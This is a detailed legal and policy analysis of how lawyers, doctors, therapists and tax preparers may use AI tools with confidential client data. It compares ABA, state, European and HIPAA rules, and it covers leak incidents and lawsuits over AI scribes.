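Keeping the notes in separate compartments may not fully solve this. In one CIMemories profile, several notes describe a man and his girlfriend, and a later note records that "she" began weekly therapy. If software files that note apart from the others, the model can no longer identify who is in therapy. A doctor's assistant could confuse a patient with the patient's wife in the same way. *PersistBench* suggests checking whether a memory is relevant before using it, while *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes a boundary based on the audience.

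A memory can also affect an answer without appearing in it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) tests whether someone can tell from a model's output on a routine task that a particular memory was in its prompt, and counts this as a leak even if nobody can read the memory itself. In the lawyer's case, the second client's opening offer might end up closer to the first client's figure, and neither client could tell.

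### Comparison with memorisation

There are documented exposures through routes other than training, but no confirmed case of a commercial model reproducing a client's file from its training data. The documented incidents differ greatly in who, if anyone, received the material.

| Case | Known scale | Who received private material |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT fault, March 2023 | Payment details of 1.2% of active Plus subscribers possibly exposed | Other users, who saw chat titles |
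| Shared prompt caches, 2024 | 7 of 17 providers | Nobody; the researchers sent random letters |
| Ontario hospital, September 2024 | 7 patients | People on a 65-person invitation list |
| Searchable ChatGPT links, 2025 | Over 4,500 conversations | Potentially anyone using Google |
| Filevine, 2025 | One law firm; nearly 100,000 search results | The researcher who reported it |
| DocketWise, 2025–2026 | 116,666 people | An intruder |
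| Copilot labels, January 2026 | Some business users | Nobody new, according to Microsoft |
| 302.ai, October 2026 | 17.6 million files | Cybernews; no confirmed malicious access |

Of the eight cases, only the hospital, Filevine and DocketWise ones clearly involved professionals' files, and the DocketWise intruder did not need a fault in an AI tool. No opponent is known to have obtained a client's secret in any of the eight, and they are better evidence of leaks of private material than of harm to clients.

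Ordinary leaks are also easier to recognise than leaks of memorised material, which skews the comparison between them. A user who sees a stranger's chat titles knows that something is wrong, and the company can check its logs. Companies must also report some breaches to a regulator, as DocketWise did to the attorney general of Maine. But a secret that a model repeats from its training data can look invented, and the provider's logs would not show that it was real.

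The incidents also do not give a rate for either kind of leak. Calculating one would require the total number of conversations that users shared, to compare with the 4,500 that were indexed, and the total number of files that professionals put into these tools, to compare with the few known leaks. The incidents also provide little evidence about assistants that have memory and can search a firm's files, because these are newer and there has been less time for failures to occur and become public.

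## What do the lawyers' professional bodies require?

Lawyers in the United States follow the confidentiality rules of the state that licenses them. The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary body, publishes model rules and opinions that are not binding by themselves, though state bars often follow them. In July 2024 its ethics committee applied the model rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. Much of the later American debate is about how much that opinion requires.

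### Formal Opinion 512

Before a lawyer enters client information into an AI tool, the committee expects the lawyer to work out who else could see it. 2Civility's *Breaking Down the ABA's Guidance on Using Generative AI in Legal Practice* explains that this includes people inside and outside the firm, and that the duty also protects former and prospective clients. The lawyer then has to weigh most of the factors that decide whether efforts to prevent a leak are reasonable, such as how sensitive the information is and how hard safeguards are to implement. Steve Leben, a law professor and former appellate judge, points out in *AI, Confidentiality, and the Stratified Legal Profession* that the opinion leaves out the cost of safeguards.

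The committee was most worried about "self-learning" tools, which 2Civility describes as tools that learn from themselves as they process more data. Such a tool could learn from the client information a lawyer enters and later reveal it to a stranger, to a colleague behind an information barrier, or to a colleague who uses it for another client without knowing where it came from. Katten's *ABA Weighs In on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* reports the committee's conclusion that a lawyer needs a client's informed consent before entering any of that client's information, because many of these tools could reveal it in what they write for other people.

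Under the model rules, consent is informed only if the lawyer has explained the material risks and the reasonable alternatives. For an AI tool, the committee wants the lawyer to tell the client why they would use it, what kinds of information they would enter, how others could use that information against the client, and how the tool would help. The lawyer must also explain the extent of the risk that later users will get the information.

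The lawyer would therefore need to tell the woman suing her former employer that the memo contains the lowest sum she would accept, and that the employer could use this figure to hold down its offer. The lawyer should also tell her that it is possible to leave the figure out, or to use a service that does not train on customers' text. The committee does not consider a standard sentence in the engagement letter enough. She would probably have signed the letter before the memo existed, and she would have learned nothing from it about the tool or the figure.

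One part of this explanation is almost impossible to give, because nobody outside the provider can measure how likely a later user is to obtain the memo from a commercial model. A lawyer could honestly say only that the chance is probably very small and that the provider has published no figure.

The opinion is also inconsistent about when a lawyer needs the client's consent. Its discussion of confidentiality requires consent only for self-learning tools, but its discussion of communication refers back to that rule without the limit, so any use of client information in a generative AI tool would seem to need consent. The narrower reading is better, because the later passage gives no separate reason for a wider rule. Some commentators have nevertheless preferred the wider one. Leben cites an article in an ABA newsletter that advised lawyers to get consent even for a firm's "closed system".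 The committee noted that its conclusion rested on the tools of 2024 and that new technology might change it.

Even if a tool does not learn from its users, the lawyer has the same duties as when using any other outside supplier. The committee took these largely from earlier opinions on cloud computing. The lawyer should check that the tool's settings keep client information confidential, that the provider's promise of confidentiality is enforceable, and that the provider will report a breach or a legal demand for the data. The lawyer should also find out whether the provider keeps the information after the contract ends or claims any rights in it. These checks get less attention than the consent rule, but they deal with stored copies, which are usually the greater danger.

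### How well "self-learning" describes the tools

Mainstream chatbots do not learn from a memo as they answer questions about it. The memo could reach another user through training only if the provider used the chat to train a later model. Even then, models rarely reproduce a text that appears only once in a large training set.

The committee wrote that the output "could" lead to disclosure, and that remains true. All six consumer chatbots that King and colleagues studied appeared to train on chats by default. The opinion's consent rule therefore applies to them on their default settings, even if the risk from one memo is small.

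The D.C. Bar's ethics committee described the technology differently in April 2024, stating that the information available to a generative AI product is "confined to the dataset on which the GAI has been trained" (quoted in Internet for Lawyers' *Ethics Opinions Covering Lawyers’ Use of Generative AI (Artificial Intelligence)*, 2026). This is a fair description of a model's weights, but it is misleading about current products, which can also search the web, retrieve a firm's files and read saved notes about the user.

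Those features make the ABA's fear more realistic within a firm. A retrieval system with poor permissions, or an assistant's memory, can pass on the $400,000 figure without any change to the model. So a supplier could truthfully say that its product is not self-learning even though it leaks information in the way the committee feared.

A lawyer who relies on the label would ask for consent before using a consumer chatbot that might train on the memo, but not before connecting an assistant to every file in the firm. It makes more sense to apply the committee's reason for the rule and ask whether the tool's output could reveal one client's information to somebody who should not have it. But that question does not cover the provider's stored copy, which an employee, an intruder or a court might obtain without using the model.

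### How the states differ

California has rewritten its guidance and passed a statute. *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (Mohebbi and Brewer, 2026) reproduces the old and new guidance. In 2023 the State Bar told lawyers not to enter confidential information into any tool without adequate protections, and to anonymise client information. In May 2026 its trustees approved a version that drops the instruction to anonymise and tells lawyers not to enter confidential information into a tool that "may present material risks to confidentiality or security" unless the client gives informed consent. A client can now accept a risk that the old text ruled out, and a lawyer whose tool presents no material risk does not need consent.

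Wilson Elser's *California State Bar Issues 2026 Ethics Guidance on AI Use* (2026), a law firm's summary, leaves out the condition about material risks and says that a lawyer may not enter confidential information into AI without informed consent. A lawyer who relied on the summary would ask clients for consent far more often than the guidance requires.

The State Bar of California also wants to define what it means to "reveal" a secret. In March 2026 its *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted exposing information to an AI tool as revealing it if this created a "material risk" of use inconsistent with the lawyer's duty. In June the State Bar changed this to a "substantial risk" and added factors to consider, such as whether the provider retains the data or trains on it, how good its security is and whether unauthorised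 people could get access. The State Bar's *Public Comment* page lists the AI amendments as open for comment until 12 January 2027, so the definition is not yet in force.

The June draft also weakened a proposed duty to tell clients about AI. The March draft would have required lawyers to inform the client when a technology presents a significant risk or materially affects the scope, cost or conduct of the case. The June draft requires them only to evaluate their communication obligations. Morris (2026), in *Supplemental Public Comment on COPRAC’s June 2026 Modified AI Rule Proposals*, objected that some lawyers would now disclose every routine task and others would disclose nothing. Morris suggested wording very close to what the State Bar had just removed.

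The California Legislature also made its own rule, *Senate Bill No. 574* (2026), which the governor approved on 30 September 2026. According to *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026), it applies from 1 January 2027 and requires lawyers to keep confidential, personal and other nonpublic information out of generative AI systems. Read literally, that summary means a firm could not use even a private system on its own files.

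The bill's wording was narrower. *California's SB 574*, by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, analyses an early draft that covered only "public" AI systems. Morris describes the July draft as restricting systems that lack appropriate access restrictions, and Captain Compliance, a privacy software company, reports that the later text contains an exception that depends on access to the input.

A test based on access can give a different answer from the ABA's test. If the lawyer in the settlement case uses a consumer account with training switched off, the tool is arguably no longer self-learning, but the provider's staff may still read chats flagged by its software. It is unclear whether the statute permits that much access. The law firm Holland & Knight, which Carolino quotes, thinks the statute might rule out some consumer tools.

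Other states range from permissive to very strict. Leben notes that Texas warns lawyers against needlessly avoiding technology that could save their clients time and money, while Washington cautions against consumer tools if the lawyer cannot reasonably be sure of confidentiality. The NY Daily Record (2024) reports that the New York City bar's ethics committee distinguishes closed systems, built on a firm's own protected databases, from tools that share what users enter. West Virginia is the strictest; according to Internet for Lawyers, its disciplinary board advises lawyers to consult clients before using AI in their cases and to get their written consent.

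| Authority | When the client must agree | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ABA Opinion 512 | Before client information goes into a self-learning tool | Persuasive, 2024 |
| California guidance | If the tool may present material risks | Guidance, May 2026 |
| Florida Opinion 24-1 | Recommended before a third party's AI receives confidential data | Advisory, 2024 |
| West Virginia Opinion 24-01 | Before any use of AI in the case, in writing | Advisory, 2024 |
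| Germany, section 43e | If the service directly serves one client's case | Statute |
| France | Consent does not release the lawyer from secrecy | Criminal law and professional rules |

The Illinois ARDC, the state's disciplinary agency for lawyers, agrees that any consent the rules require must be informed, but gives lawyers more discretion over how much else to tell clients. It offers a sample notice that firms can adapt for engagement papers or a website. Such a notice is a sensible way to tell clients about a firm's routine tools, but it would not be enough where Opinion 512 requires consent.

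### Tools that act on their own

Asking the client before each use is harder when the software selects what to open. California's 2026 guidance deals with AI agents, which can carry out a series of tasks without a new instruction for each. An agent may have constant access to a firm's email and client files, and the guidance warns that a badly configured one could disclose information across matters. Lawyers must limit that access and must not let an agent send client information outside the firm without appropriate safeguards and human review.

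These limits address the leaks that have happened better than the ABA's consent rule does. In the Ontario hospital case, a transcription tool joined a meeting by itself and emailed the results to 65 people. Human review before anything left the system would have given someone a chance to stop the email, but a patient's earlier consent to transcription would not have prevented it.

Florida may soon have rules on agents too. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) reports that a Florida Bar committee was due to vote on a draft opinion in the second week of December, with a final vote likely in the spring. The draft recommends telling clients when they are communicating with an AI program and when an agent is recording their conversations with their lawyer. It also says lawyers should warn clients that their own chats with an outside AI service may not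 be privileged. That warning covers material the lawyer never handled, such as the woman's questions to a chatbot about what her case is worth.

According to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026), lawyers in Oregon may use AI agents to interview prospective clients, on conditions that include protecting confidential information. Consent is difficult to obtain because the agent may be a person's first contact with the firm. Unless the agent explains who will receive the facts of the case before asking about them, the person will disclose them without knowing. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on 31 October, include a separate guideline on systems with authority to act.

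### England, continental Europe and Canada

In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority's code lets solicitors disclose a client's affairs only if the client consents or the law requires or permits it. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, advises against putting confidential data into free online tools. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, has told them to be extremely careful not to share privileged or confidential information with language models.

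The Upper Tribunal's immigration chamber went further in a decision published in February 2026 about lawyers who had filed invented case citations. According to the Law Society Gazette, it added that uploading confidential documents to a tool such as ChatGPT places them "on the internet in the public domain", breaches confidentiality and waives privilege. It said that lawyers should report such uploads to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator. It also contrasted these tools with closed ones such as Microsoft Copilot.

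The tribunal's description of the technology is wrong, because a private chat is not on the public internet unless the user shares it or the provider leaks it. A better reason to call the upload a breach is that the provider may keep the text, let its staff read it and train on it, all without the client's agreement. In the *Gazette* article, the solicitor Peter Lee notes that the remark was an observation and not a binding ruling in a privilege dispute. Even so, an English solicitor would be unwise to test it by uploading a client's memo.

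Germany has the most precise rules. Under section 203 of the Criminal Code, a lawyer who reveals a client's secret without authority can be jailed for up to a year or fined. Before a reform in 2017, it was doubtful whether lawyers could lawfully let an outside computer company handle client files. Under the section as it now stands, sharing a secret with the lawyer's own assistants does not count as disclosure. Sharing it with an outside provider does, but is lawful if the provider contributes to the lawyer's work and needs the information to do so.

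Section 43e of the Federal Lawyers' Act adds the conditions for lawyers. They must choose the provider carefully and stop using it if it breaks the rules. They need a contract in text form that binds the provider to secrecy and warns it of the criminal penalties for a breach. The contract must limit the provider to the secrets it needs for the service and say whether the provider may use subcontractors, who must then also be bound to secrecy. If the provider works abroad, secrets there must have protection comparable to Germany's, unless the material does not need it.

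A German lawyer who pasted the settlement memo into an ordinary consumer account would probably fail to meet several of these conditions. Standard consumer terms contain no warning about German criminal law, and training a future model on the memo is not necessary to produce a negotiating plan. The condition on foreign providers is harder to apply. The New York order that made OpenAI keep deleted chats is one reason to doubt that an American service gives comparable protection, but the answer would also depend on whether and where the provider stores the text.

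German lawyers generally do not need a client's consent to use a provider that meets the conditions, unless the service directly serves that one client's case, as a translator's or outside expert's would. A chatbot subscription for the whole office looks like general office equipment, while hiring an AI company to analyse one client's documents looks more like hiring an expert. Even with consent, the lawyer must choose the provider carefully and have a proper contract, unless the client expressly gives up those protections. Under the ABA's opinion, by contrast, consent allows the lawyer to use a risky tool.

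Client consent counts for even less under French law. Revealing a professional secret carries up to a year in prison and a fine of €15,000 under article 226-13 of the Penal Code. The profession's national rules describe the lawyer's secret as general, absolute and unlimited in time, and on the traditional view not even the client can release the lawyer from it. A client's written consent therefore could not make an unsafe chatbot acceptable. The rules do allow for lawyers needing help, but a lawyer must make staff and anyone else who cooperates in the work respect the secret, and is answerable for their breaches.

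The code of conduct of the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe, which represents the national bars, similarly says that lawyers must require anyone they engage to help provide their services to observe the same confidentiality. The code was not written for chatbots, and it is hard to apply to a company that offers everyone the same terms and rarely negotiates. Cook (2026), in *Assessing Risk & Protecting Personal Data*, suggests that the ABA could use the European Union's approach to AI as a model for protecting personal data.

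Canada's rules are closer to those of the United States. The model code of its law societies requires lawyers to hold client information in strict confidence, but allows disclosure that the client has expressly or impliedly authorised. Diab (2026), in *Can Small-Firm Lawyers Use AI Without Compromising Client Confidentiality?*, writes that lawyers at small firms find ChatGPT and Claude useful and fairly cheap, but still do not know whether they may upload client documents.

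### Is the provider an outsider?

Much of the disagreement is about whether a lawyer "reveals" a secret by sending it to a company that has promised to protect it. Leben gives two arguments that lawyers normally need no consent. First, sending the text may not reveal anything if law and contract limit what the provider can do with it. Second, if it does reveal something, the client has impliedly authorised it, just as clients authorise lawyers to use couriers and outside copying services.

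He relies on a 1999 ABA opinion that let lawyers send client information by unencrypted email. The committee knew that administrators at email companies could read messages for some purposes, within limits set by federal law and company policy. It also noted that commercial mail services reserve the right to open packages, and nobody thinks this makes them unfit for confidential letters. For highly sensitive information, the committee told lawyers to consult the client.

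The comparison with email works well for a business service that does not train on inputs and deletes them soon, but less well for a consumer chatbot. Unlike a courier, an AI company can use the contents of a memo to improve its product. Many of the limits on the company also come from its own terms, which it can change. Anthropic did so in 2025, when it began training on consumer chats unless users opted out. Leben accepts that tools of this kind can create real risks, and confines his argument to "bounded" services. He also admits that no formal opinion has yet explicitly stated his conclusion.

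California's proposed definition seems stricter than Leben's position but may have the same result. Exposing a secret to an AI tool would count as revealing it only if the risk of misuse were substantial. A lawyer who used a service that doesn't train on or retain client material could therefore argue that they had revealed nothing and had nothing to ask the client about. The German approach is clearer because it treats the provider as receiving a secret and specifies what the provider must promise in return.

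Leben's two arguments lead to different results if a client objects. The objection ends any implied authority, but if sending the text reveals nothing, the lawyer might claim to need no authority. California's guidance avoids that result by requiring lawyers to follow any client instruction that limits the use of AI.

Implied authority is also hard to judge for the settlement memo. Leben's examples of highly sensitive material include classified documents and sealed information whose disclosure would cause grave harm. He thinks bounded tools are generally suitable for the confidential but less extreme material that makes up most legal work. By those examples the memo might count as ordinary, yet it contains a number that would be very valuable to one particular reader. A client might well object to her lawyer using AI on a memo that mentions the $400,000, even if she would let him use it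 to summarise the employment contract.

### Who can afford the safer service

Leben's main complaint is that ethics guidance is implicitly written for large firms with staff to negotiate contracts. He imagines a lawyer working alone who pays for a consumer service, turns off training, checks that the terms limit retention and enters only what the task needs. Under the ABA's comment, cost is relevant to whether her efforts are reasonable. But Leben found no formal opinion that applies this factor to the choice between consumer and business AI services, so she cannot tell whether she has done enough.

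In *Artificial Intelligence Use Best Practices Under Existing Professional Conduct Rules*, the Alabama State Bar acknowledges that small and large firms have different resources and risks, but it applies the same duties to all of them.

The complaint is fair, since a rule of reasonable efforts should not require every lawyer to buy the most secure product on the market. But a sole practitioner's client has as much to lose as a large firm's, and cost cannot excuse skipping a free precaution. The lawyer in the settlement case could delete the $400,000 before pasting in the memo, ask for a negotiating plan that works for any minimum figure, and put the number back by hand.

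## What do the rules require of doctors, therapists and accountants?

A patient's record has to be shared more widely than a lawyer's file, which usually stays with a small team. The family doctor's note may reach a receptionist, a specialist, a pharmacist and an insurer, often without anyone asking the patient first. The rules on medical secrecy therefore depend heavily on why people share information, and much of the detail comes from data-protection law.

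The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, lets them rely on implied consent when they share information for a patient's own care. Its *Confidentiality* guidance, in force since 2017 with later amendments, allows this only if patients can find out how doctors use their information and that they can object, the patient has not objected, and the recipient understands that the information is confidential. A referral letter to a specialist easily meets these conditions. Giving the patient's notes to a chatbot company so that its model can write the letter is harder to justify, because few patients would expect this and a consumer service may keep the text for its own purposes.

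The World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, revised its statement on AI in October 2025. The statement keeps physicians responsible for decisions that AI informs and calls for the protection of patients' data. These are principles, so a doctor choosing a product needs national law for the details. The association's Declaration of Taipei is more relevant to training models, because it generally requires a patient's consent before anyone adds their data to a health database for purposes beyond their own care.

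Section 203 of the German Criminal Code covers doctors as well as lawyers and lets both use an outside computer company on the same terms. But a doctor who fails to bind the company to secrecy commits an offence if someone there reveals a patient's secret. Doctors have no federal equivalent of the detailed contract rules for lawyers in section 43e, although their model professional code also asks for a written promise of secrecy. Training a model on a patient's note would be as hard to justify under section 203 as training it on a client's memo.

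### When a clinic needs an agreement

American doctors must first work out whether the chatbot company is a business associate, because HIPAA requires a written agreement with business associates. HHS gives an independent medical transcriptionist as an example of a business associate, and a chatbot does similar work when it turns a note into a letter.

Two exceptions to the requirement for an agreement do not cover the doctor's use of a chatbot. The first lets a clinic send records to another health care provider for treatment, but a chatbot company is not a health care provider. The second covers the postal service and electronic equivalents that merely carry information, and a company that uses a model to write a letter from the doctor's note does more than carry it.

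HHS's *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions* (2013) lists ten things the agreement must do. Among other duties, the supplier must use patient information only as the contract allows, protect it, report any other use or disclosure, and open its records to HHS. It must also hold subcontractors to the same restrictions, which is relevant because companies that sell medical software often use another company's model. When the contract ends, the supplier must return or destroy all the patient information "if feasible", a requirement that is easy to apply to stored notes but hard to apply to a model trained on them.

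None of the ten terms deals specifically with AI. *Healthcare AI Deployment Compliance Through Contracting BAAs and Data Governance* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, advises clinics to define who owns the data, how long the supplier keeps them and whether it may reuse them.

### May the supplier train on patients' notes?

A business associate may use patient information only as its contract allows. According to the regulation reproduced in Bricker's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, the contract cannot, with limited exceptions, allow anything that would break the Privacy Rule if the clinic did it. Training a model that the supplier will sell to others does not obviously count as treatment, payment or the clinic's own operations, so the clinic could not simply permit it.

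*From Algorithm to Exam Room*, an article in a New York State Bar Association health law journal, concludes that such training "will not necessarily fall within these categories". Morgan Lewis (2026) says more firmly that organisations cannot rely on identifiable patient information to train a general-purpose model. The firm accepts training only in a proprietary closed system, with appropriate permissions and a procedure for destroying the data. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records might meet those conditions, but such models can reproduce patients' records.

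A supplier might counter that improving its product is part of its "proper management and administration". Holland & Hart, another law firm, identifies this as one of two exceptions that let a business associate use patient information for its own purposes. The regulation does not define the phrase, but HHS treats it as an exception to a general ban on independent use, and little of that ban would remain if the exception covered all product development.

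The other exception covers data aggregation, in which a supplier combines several clients' records to analyse their operations. Morgan Lewis' *Feeding the Machine* (2026) warns that permission for this may not cover using the same data for broader AI development.

A supplier could also describe its work as research, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) treated the question of whether it is research as paramount. Even then, the supplier could not take the notes freely, because HIPAA generally requires the patient's authorisation, a formal waiver, or a restricted set of data without direct identifiers.

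Suppliers can train on patient text much more easily if they de-identify it first. According to HHS's *May a HIO de-identify information*, removing identifiers is itself a use of patient information, so the supplier needs the contract's permission to do it. Once the text is properly de-identified, HIPAA no longer applies to it, and the supplier may use it for any purpose that other laws allow. A clinic might delete every reference to training from the contract and still permit it by leaving in a line that allows de-identification.

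### Taking the patient's identity out of the note

HIPAA's two methods of de-identification would give different results for the family doctor's note. Suppose the note reads: "David Hale, born 14 March 1979, seen 3 November 2026. Chief of the Millbrook fire department. Drinking again since his wife moved out with the twins in August. Started sertraline. Dr Osei to follow up."

The first method, removing the listed identifiers, is called Safe Harbor. HHS explains how the list applies to ordinary text.

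| Detail | What the clinic does with it |
|---|---|
| David Hale | Removes it; initials would not be acceptable either |
| Birth date, visit date and "August" | Keeps only the years |
| Millbrook | Removes it, because it is smaller than a state |
| Fire chief | Removes it, because it could single him out |
| Dr Osei | May keep it |
| Drinking, wife, twins, sertraline | May keep them, unless it knows they could identify him |

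The clinic's notes would still describe a man born in 1979 whom Dr Osei saw in 2026. He has been drinking again since his wife moved out with their twins, and he takes sertraline. His wife would recognise him immediately, and a colleague might too. HHS warns that notes about a patient's history or way of life may readily identify the patient.

The note could still pass. Safe Harbor fails only if the clinic has actual knowledge that the remaining text could identify someone, which HHS defines as "clear and direct knowledge". In one HHS example, a hospital knows that the researcher receiving the data has a relative among the patients and would recognise the case. HHS adds that knowing about re-identification studies does not by itself count as actual knowledge. Here, the doctor has no reason to think that the patient's wife works for the chatbot company. The method therefore offers little protection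 if the text later leaks to someone who knows the family.

The list also allows some details that look like identifiers to stay in. In another of HHS's examples, a note contains the words "Newark, NJ" with no explanation. The clinic may keep them, because they could refer to the patient's home, a previous doctor or a car accident. A doctor who deletes the date and town from a note still reveals them to the chatbot provider if the account details show that the conversation took place on 3 November and came from a clinic in Millbrook.

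For the second method, the expert must find only a very small risk that the expected recipient could identify the patient, even with other reasonably available information, and must document the analysis. HHS sets no numerical limit for this risk. It suggests asking whether a detail stays the same over time, whether other sources list it with a name, and how few people share it.

Being a fire chief looks risky by all three tests. The job lasts for years, the town probably publishes the chief's name, and only one person holds the post. The prescription is much safer, because few outsiders have a list of who takes sertraline. Details can also identify someone in combination. According to estimates HHS cites, year of birth, sex and the first three digits of a postcode single out about 0.04% of US residents, while full birth date, sex and a five-digit postcode single out over half.

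An expert might delete the reference to the twins, replace the year of birth with a range, or change some values slightly. This can protect the patient better than following the list, but a clinic would be more likely to pay for an expert before releasing thousands of records than before writing one letter.

For a single letter, the doctor can replace the name with a code and restore it afterwards. HIPAA allows this if the code is not derived from the patient's information and the clinic keeps the key to itself. "Patient 417" would work, but "DH79" would not if it came from the patient's initials and birth year. If all the text is properly de-identified, the clinic may not need a business associate agreement. HHS's *FAQ 2085* confirms that a cloud company holding only such text is not a business associate.

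### Software that listens to the consultation

An ambient scribe records the whole appointment, transcribes it and drafts a clinical note. The doctor cannot remove anything from the recording before sending it, so the supplier may receive remarks that the doctor would never have written down, including what the patient says about his wife.

NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, published *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* in 2026. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reports that the data-protection regulator and the National Data Guardian, an adviser on patient confidentiality, contributed to it. The guidance lets clinicians rely on implied consent when they use a scribe for a patient's own care. They must tell the patient about the scribe at the start of the session, because patients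 cannot be expected to know about the new technology. If the patient refuses, the clinician must not use the scribe.

NHS England's separate advice on buying and introducing scribes, *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, is slightly different. It suggests teaching staff how to "gain permission" from patients. A clinician who read only that document might think that a patient's silence was not enough.

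Once a clinician has approved the summary, the organisation can delete the recording and transcript, unless it needs them to check the tool's safety or accuracy. NHS England offers a script in which the clinician promises the patient that both will be deleted after approval. A clinic whose supplier keeps recordings for longer would have to change the script or the contract.

NHS England also tells organisations to ensure that suppliers do not use patient data for purposes beyond the individual's care. This appears to rule out training a commercial model under an ordinary scribe contract. However, the guidance excludes the development and training of new AI products, for which NHS England says the requirements are different. It therefore does not settle whether a hospital may share recordings with a supplier for that purpose.

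NHS England keeps a registry of scribe suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves. NHS England checks only that their evidence is complete and does not endorse them. A clinic can therefore use a listing to see what a supplier has promised, but it can't tell from the listing whether anyone has tested those claims. Trials of up to four months are allowed, but the suppliers must still comply with the rules.

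### Lawsuits over recordings

HIPAA allows an American clinic to use a scribe without the patient's consent if it has the right agreement with the supplier. State recording laws can be stricter. California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it.

Jose Saucedo filed a proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system, in November 2025. He says he learned from his medical notes that a Sharp clinic had recorded his July appointment with software from the company Abridge (KPBS, 2025). He alleges that the software sent the audio to Abridge's servers, where Abridge employees could review it, and inserted false statements into patients' charts that they "were advised" of the recording and "consented". Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* reports that he wants damages and a correction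 to his records.

The alleged false statements are a particular problem for clinics. If the software writes a sentence confirming consent whether or not the doctor asked, the chart is poor evidence that the patient consented. A clinic could fix this by having the doctor record the patient's answer separately.

Holland & Knight (2026) list a second California case, *Stewart v. Kurien*, with similar claims. TechTarget reports that in April 2026 patients brought a proposed class action in federal court against Sutter Health and MemorialCare, two other California health systems that used Abridge. Alston & Bird, a law firm, points out that this complaint concerns the recording itself as well as the later use of the data, so even a contract that forbids training and requires prompt deletion would not answer the main claim. These remain allegations, and the cases do not show how often clinics record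 patients without asking.

German secrecy and recording laws also set different consent rules for doctors. Doctors may use an outside company without the patient's consent if they meet the conditions in section 203 of the Criminal Code. But section 201 punishes unauthorised recording of a private conversation with up to three years in prison, so doctors need the patient's agreement before using a scribe that records the conversation.

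Patients who want to check what a scribe heard may have trouble getting the recording. AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* describes a case against the Vancouver Clinic in Washington State by a patient, Gail Renee Raphael, who wanted the recording of a telehealth visit. State law gives patients access to their health information but excludes some material, such as information compiled solely for quality assurance or administrative purposes. Raphael argued that the exclusion did not apply, but the court ruled that patients had no right to the recordings. In England, NHS England says patients can request recordings and transcripts, and it tells organisations to pause deletion when they do.

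Glacis' *The Sharp HealthCare Complaint*, a vendor's guide, says that Sharp allegedly told Saucedo the audio would stay on the supplier's servers for about 30 days. American clinics currently have 30 days to answer a request for records, so a recording could be deleted before the answer is due. Texas Dentists for Medicaid Reform's *Final HIPAA Privacy Rule affects dental practices’ records access requirements* (2026) reports that HHS published a new privacy rule on 19 November 2026. The rule cuts the time to 15 days, with compliance due in July 2027, according to HIPAA Path's *15-Day HIPAA Access Deadline*. The shorter deadline will help only if the recording counts as part of the patient's record.

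### Psychotherapy

A therapy session may be almost entirely confidential, and NHS England accepts that clinicians may decide not to use an AI scribe in highly sensitive conversations. The American Psychological Association's 2017 ethics code is stricter about recording. Under standard 4.03, psychologists must get each client's permission before recording their voice.

HIPAA gives extra protection to psychotherapy notes, in which a mental health professional documents or analyses what was said in a counselling session. The therapist must keep them separate from the rest of the record. Most uses and disclosures then require the patient's written authorisation, even when the rules for ordinary records would require none. One exception covers "training programs" in which students and other practitioners learn under supervision, but it does not cover training a model.

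The definition leaves out prescriptions, session times, test results and summaries of diagnosis, symptoms and progress. So the fact that a patient takes an antidepressant does not get this extra protection, but the therapist's reflections on why he drinks can. A scribe could accidentally remove the protection by putting those reflections in the general chart, because they would no longer be kept separate.

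A therapist may well need the patient's authorisation to send psychotherapy notes to an AI supplier. HIPAA lets the therapist who wrote the notes use them for treatment, but giving them to an outside company is a disclosure, and a business associate agreement may not be enough to permit it. The federal courtroom privilege from *Jaffee* is separate from HIPAA and does not depend on how the therapist files the notes.

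HIPAA does not cover some American therapists, because it applies only to providers that carry out certain transactions electronically, such as billing insurers. A therapist whose patients all pay directly may therefore have no federal duty to sign an agreement with an AI supplier. State privacy law, licensing rules and professional ethics still apply, but they vary and may not address training AI models on patient information.

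### Accountants and tax preparers

Section 7216 of the US tax code makes it a crime for tax preparers to knowingly or recklessly disclose information clients give them for a return, or to use it for anything except preparing a return, unless an exception applies. The maximum penalty is a year in prison and a fine, usually capped at $1,000.

Suppose the woman's employment case settles, and her tax preparer pastes the agreement into a chatbot to ask how much of the money is taxable. The Treasury's regulations let preparers share information with other preparers in the United States, including companies that make tax software, to get help with a return. But without the client's consent, the recipient is not allowed to make "substantive determinations", which involve analysing or applying the law. Answering the preparer's question seems to require that. A general chatbot company also may not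 count as a tax preparer at all.

The preparer could reply that the chatbot is only software, like an ordinary tax program, and that a human makes the decision. The regulations predate chatbots and do not clearly settle the point. The safe choices are to get the client's signed consent that names the recipient and the purpose, or to ask a general question about settlements without entering her information.

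Training a model on client tax data is harder to defend, because improving a general AI product is not part of preparing a return. Removing names can solve the problem under HIPAA, but not here, because the tax regulations count even anonymous statistical compilations as tax return information. The main permitted uses of these compilations are running the preparer's own tax business and supporting research and public debate on taxation. A client can consent to other uses, but the preparer generally cannot make the service depend on that consent.

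Other accounting work has looser rules. The code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants requires a client's specific consent before an accountant discloses confidential information. When the disclosure is to an outside service provider, an interpretation of the code lets the accountant rely instead on a contract that requires confidentiality, if the accountant is reasonably assured that the provider can prevent unauthorised release. The international ethics code for accountants also restricts using client information to benefit the accountant, the firm or a third party. This restriction seems to cover using client information to train a supplier's product, unless the client or the law allows it.

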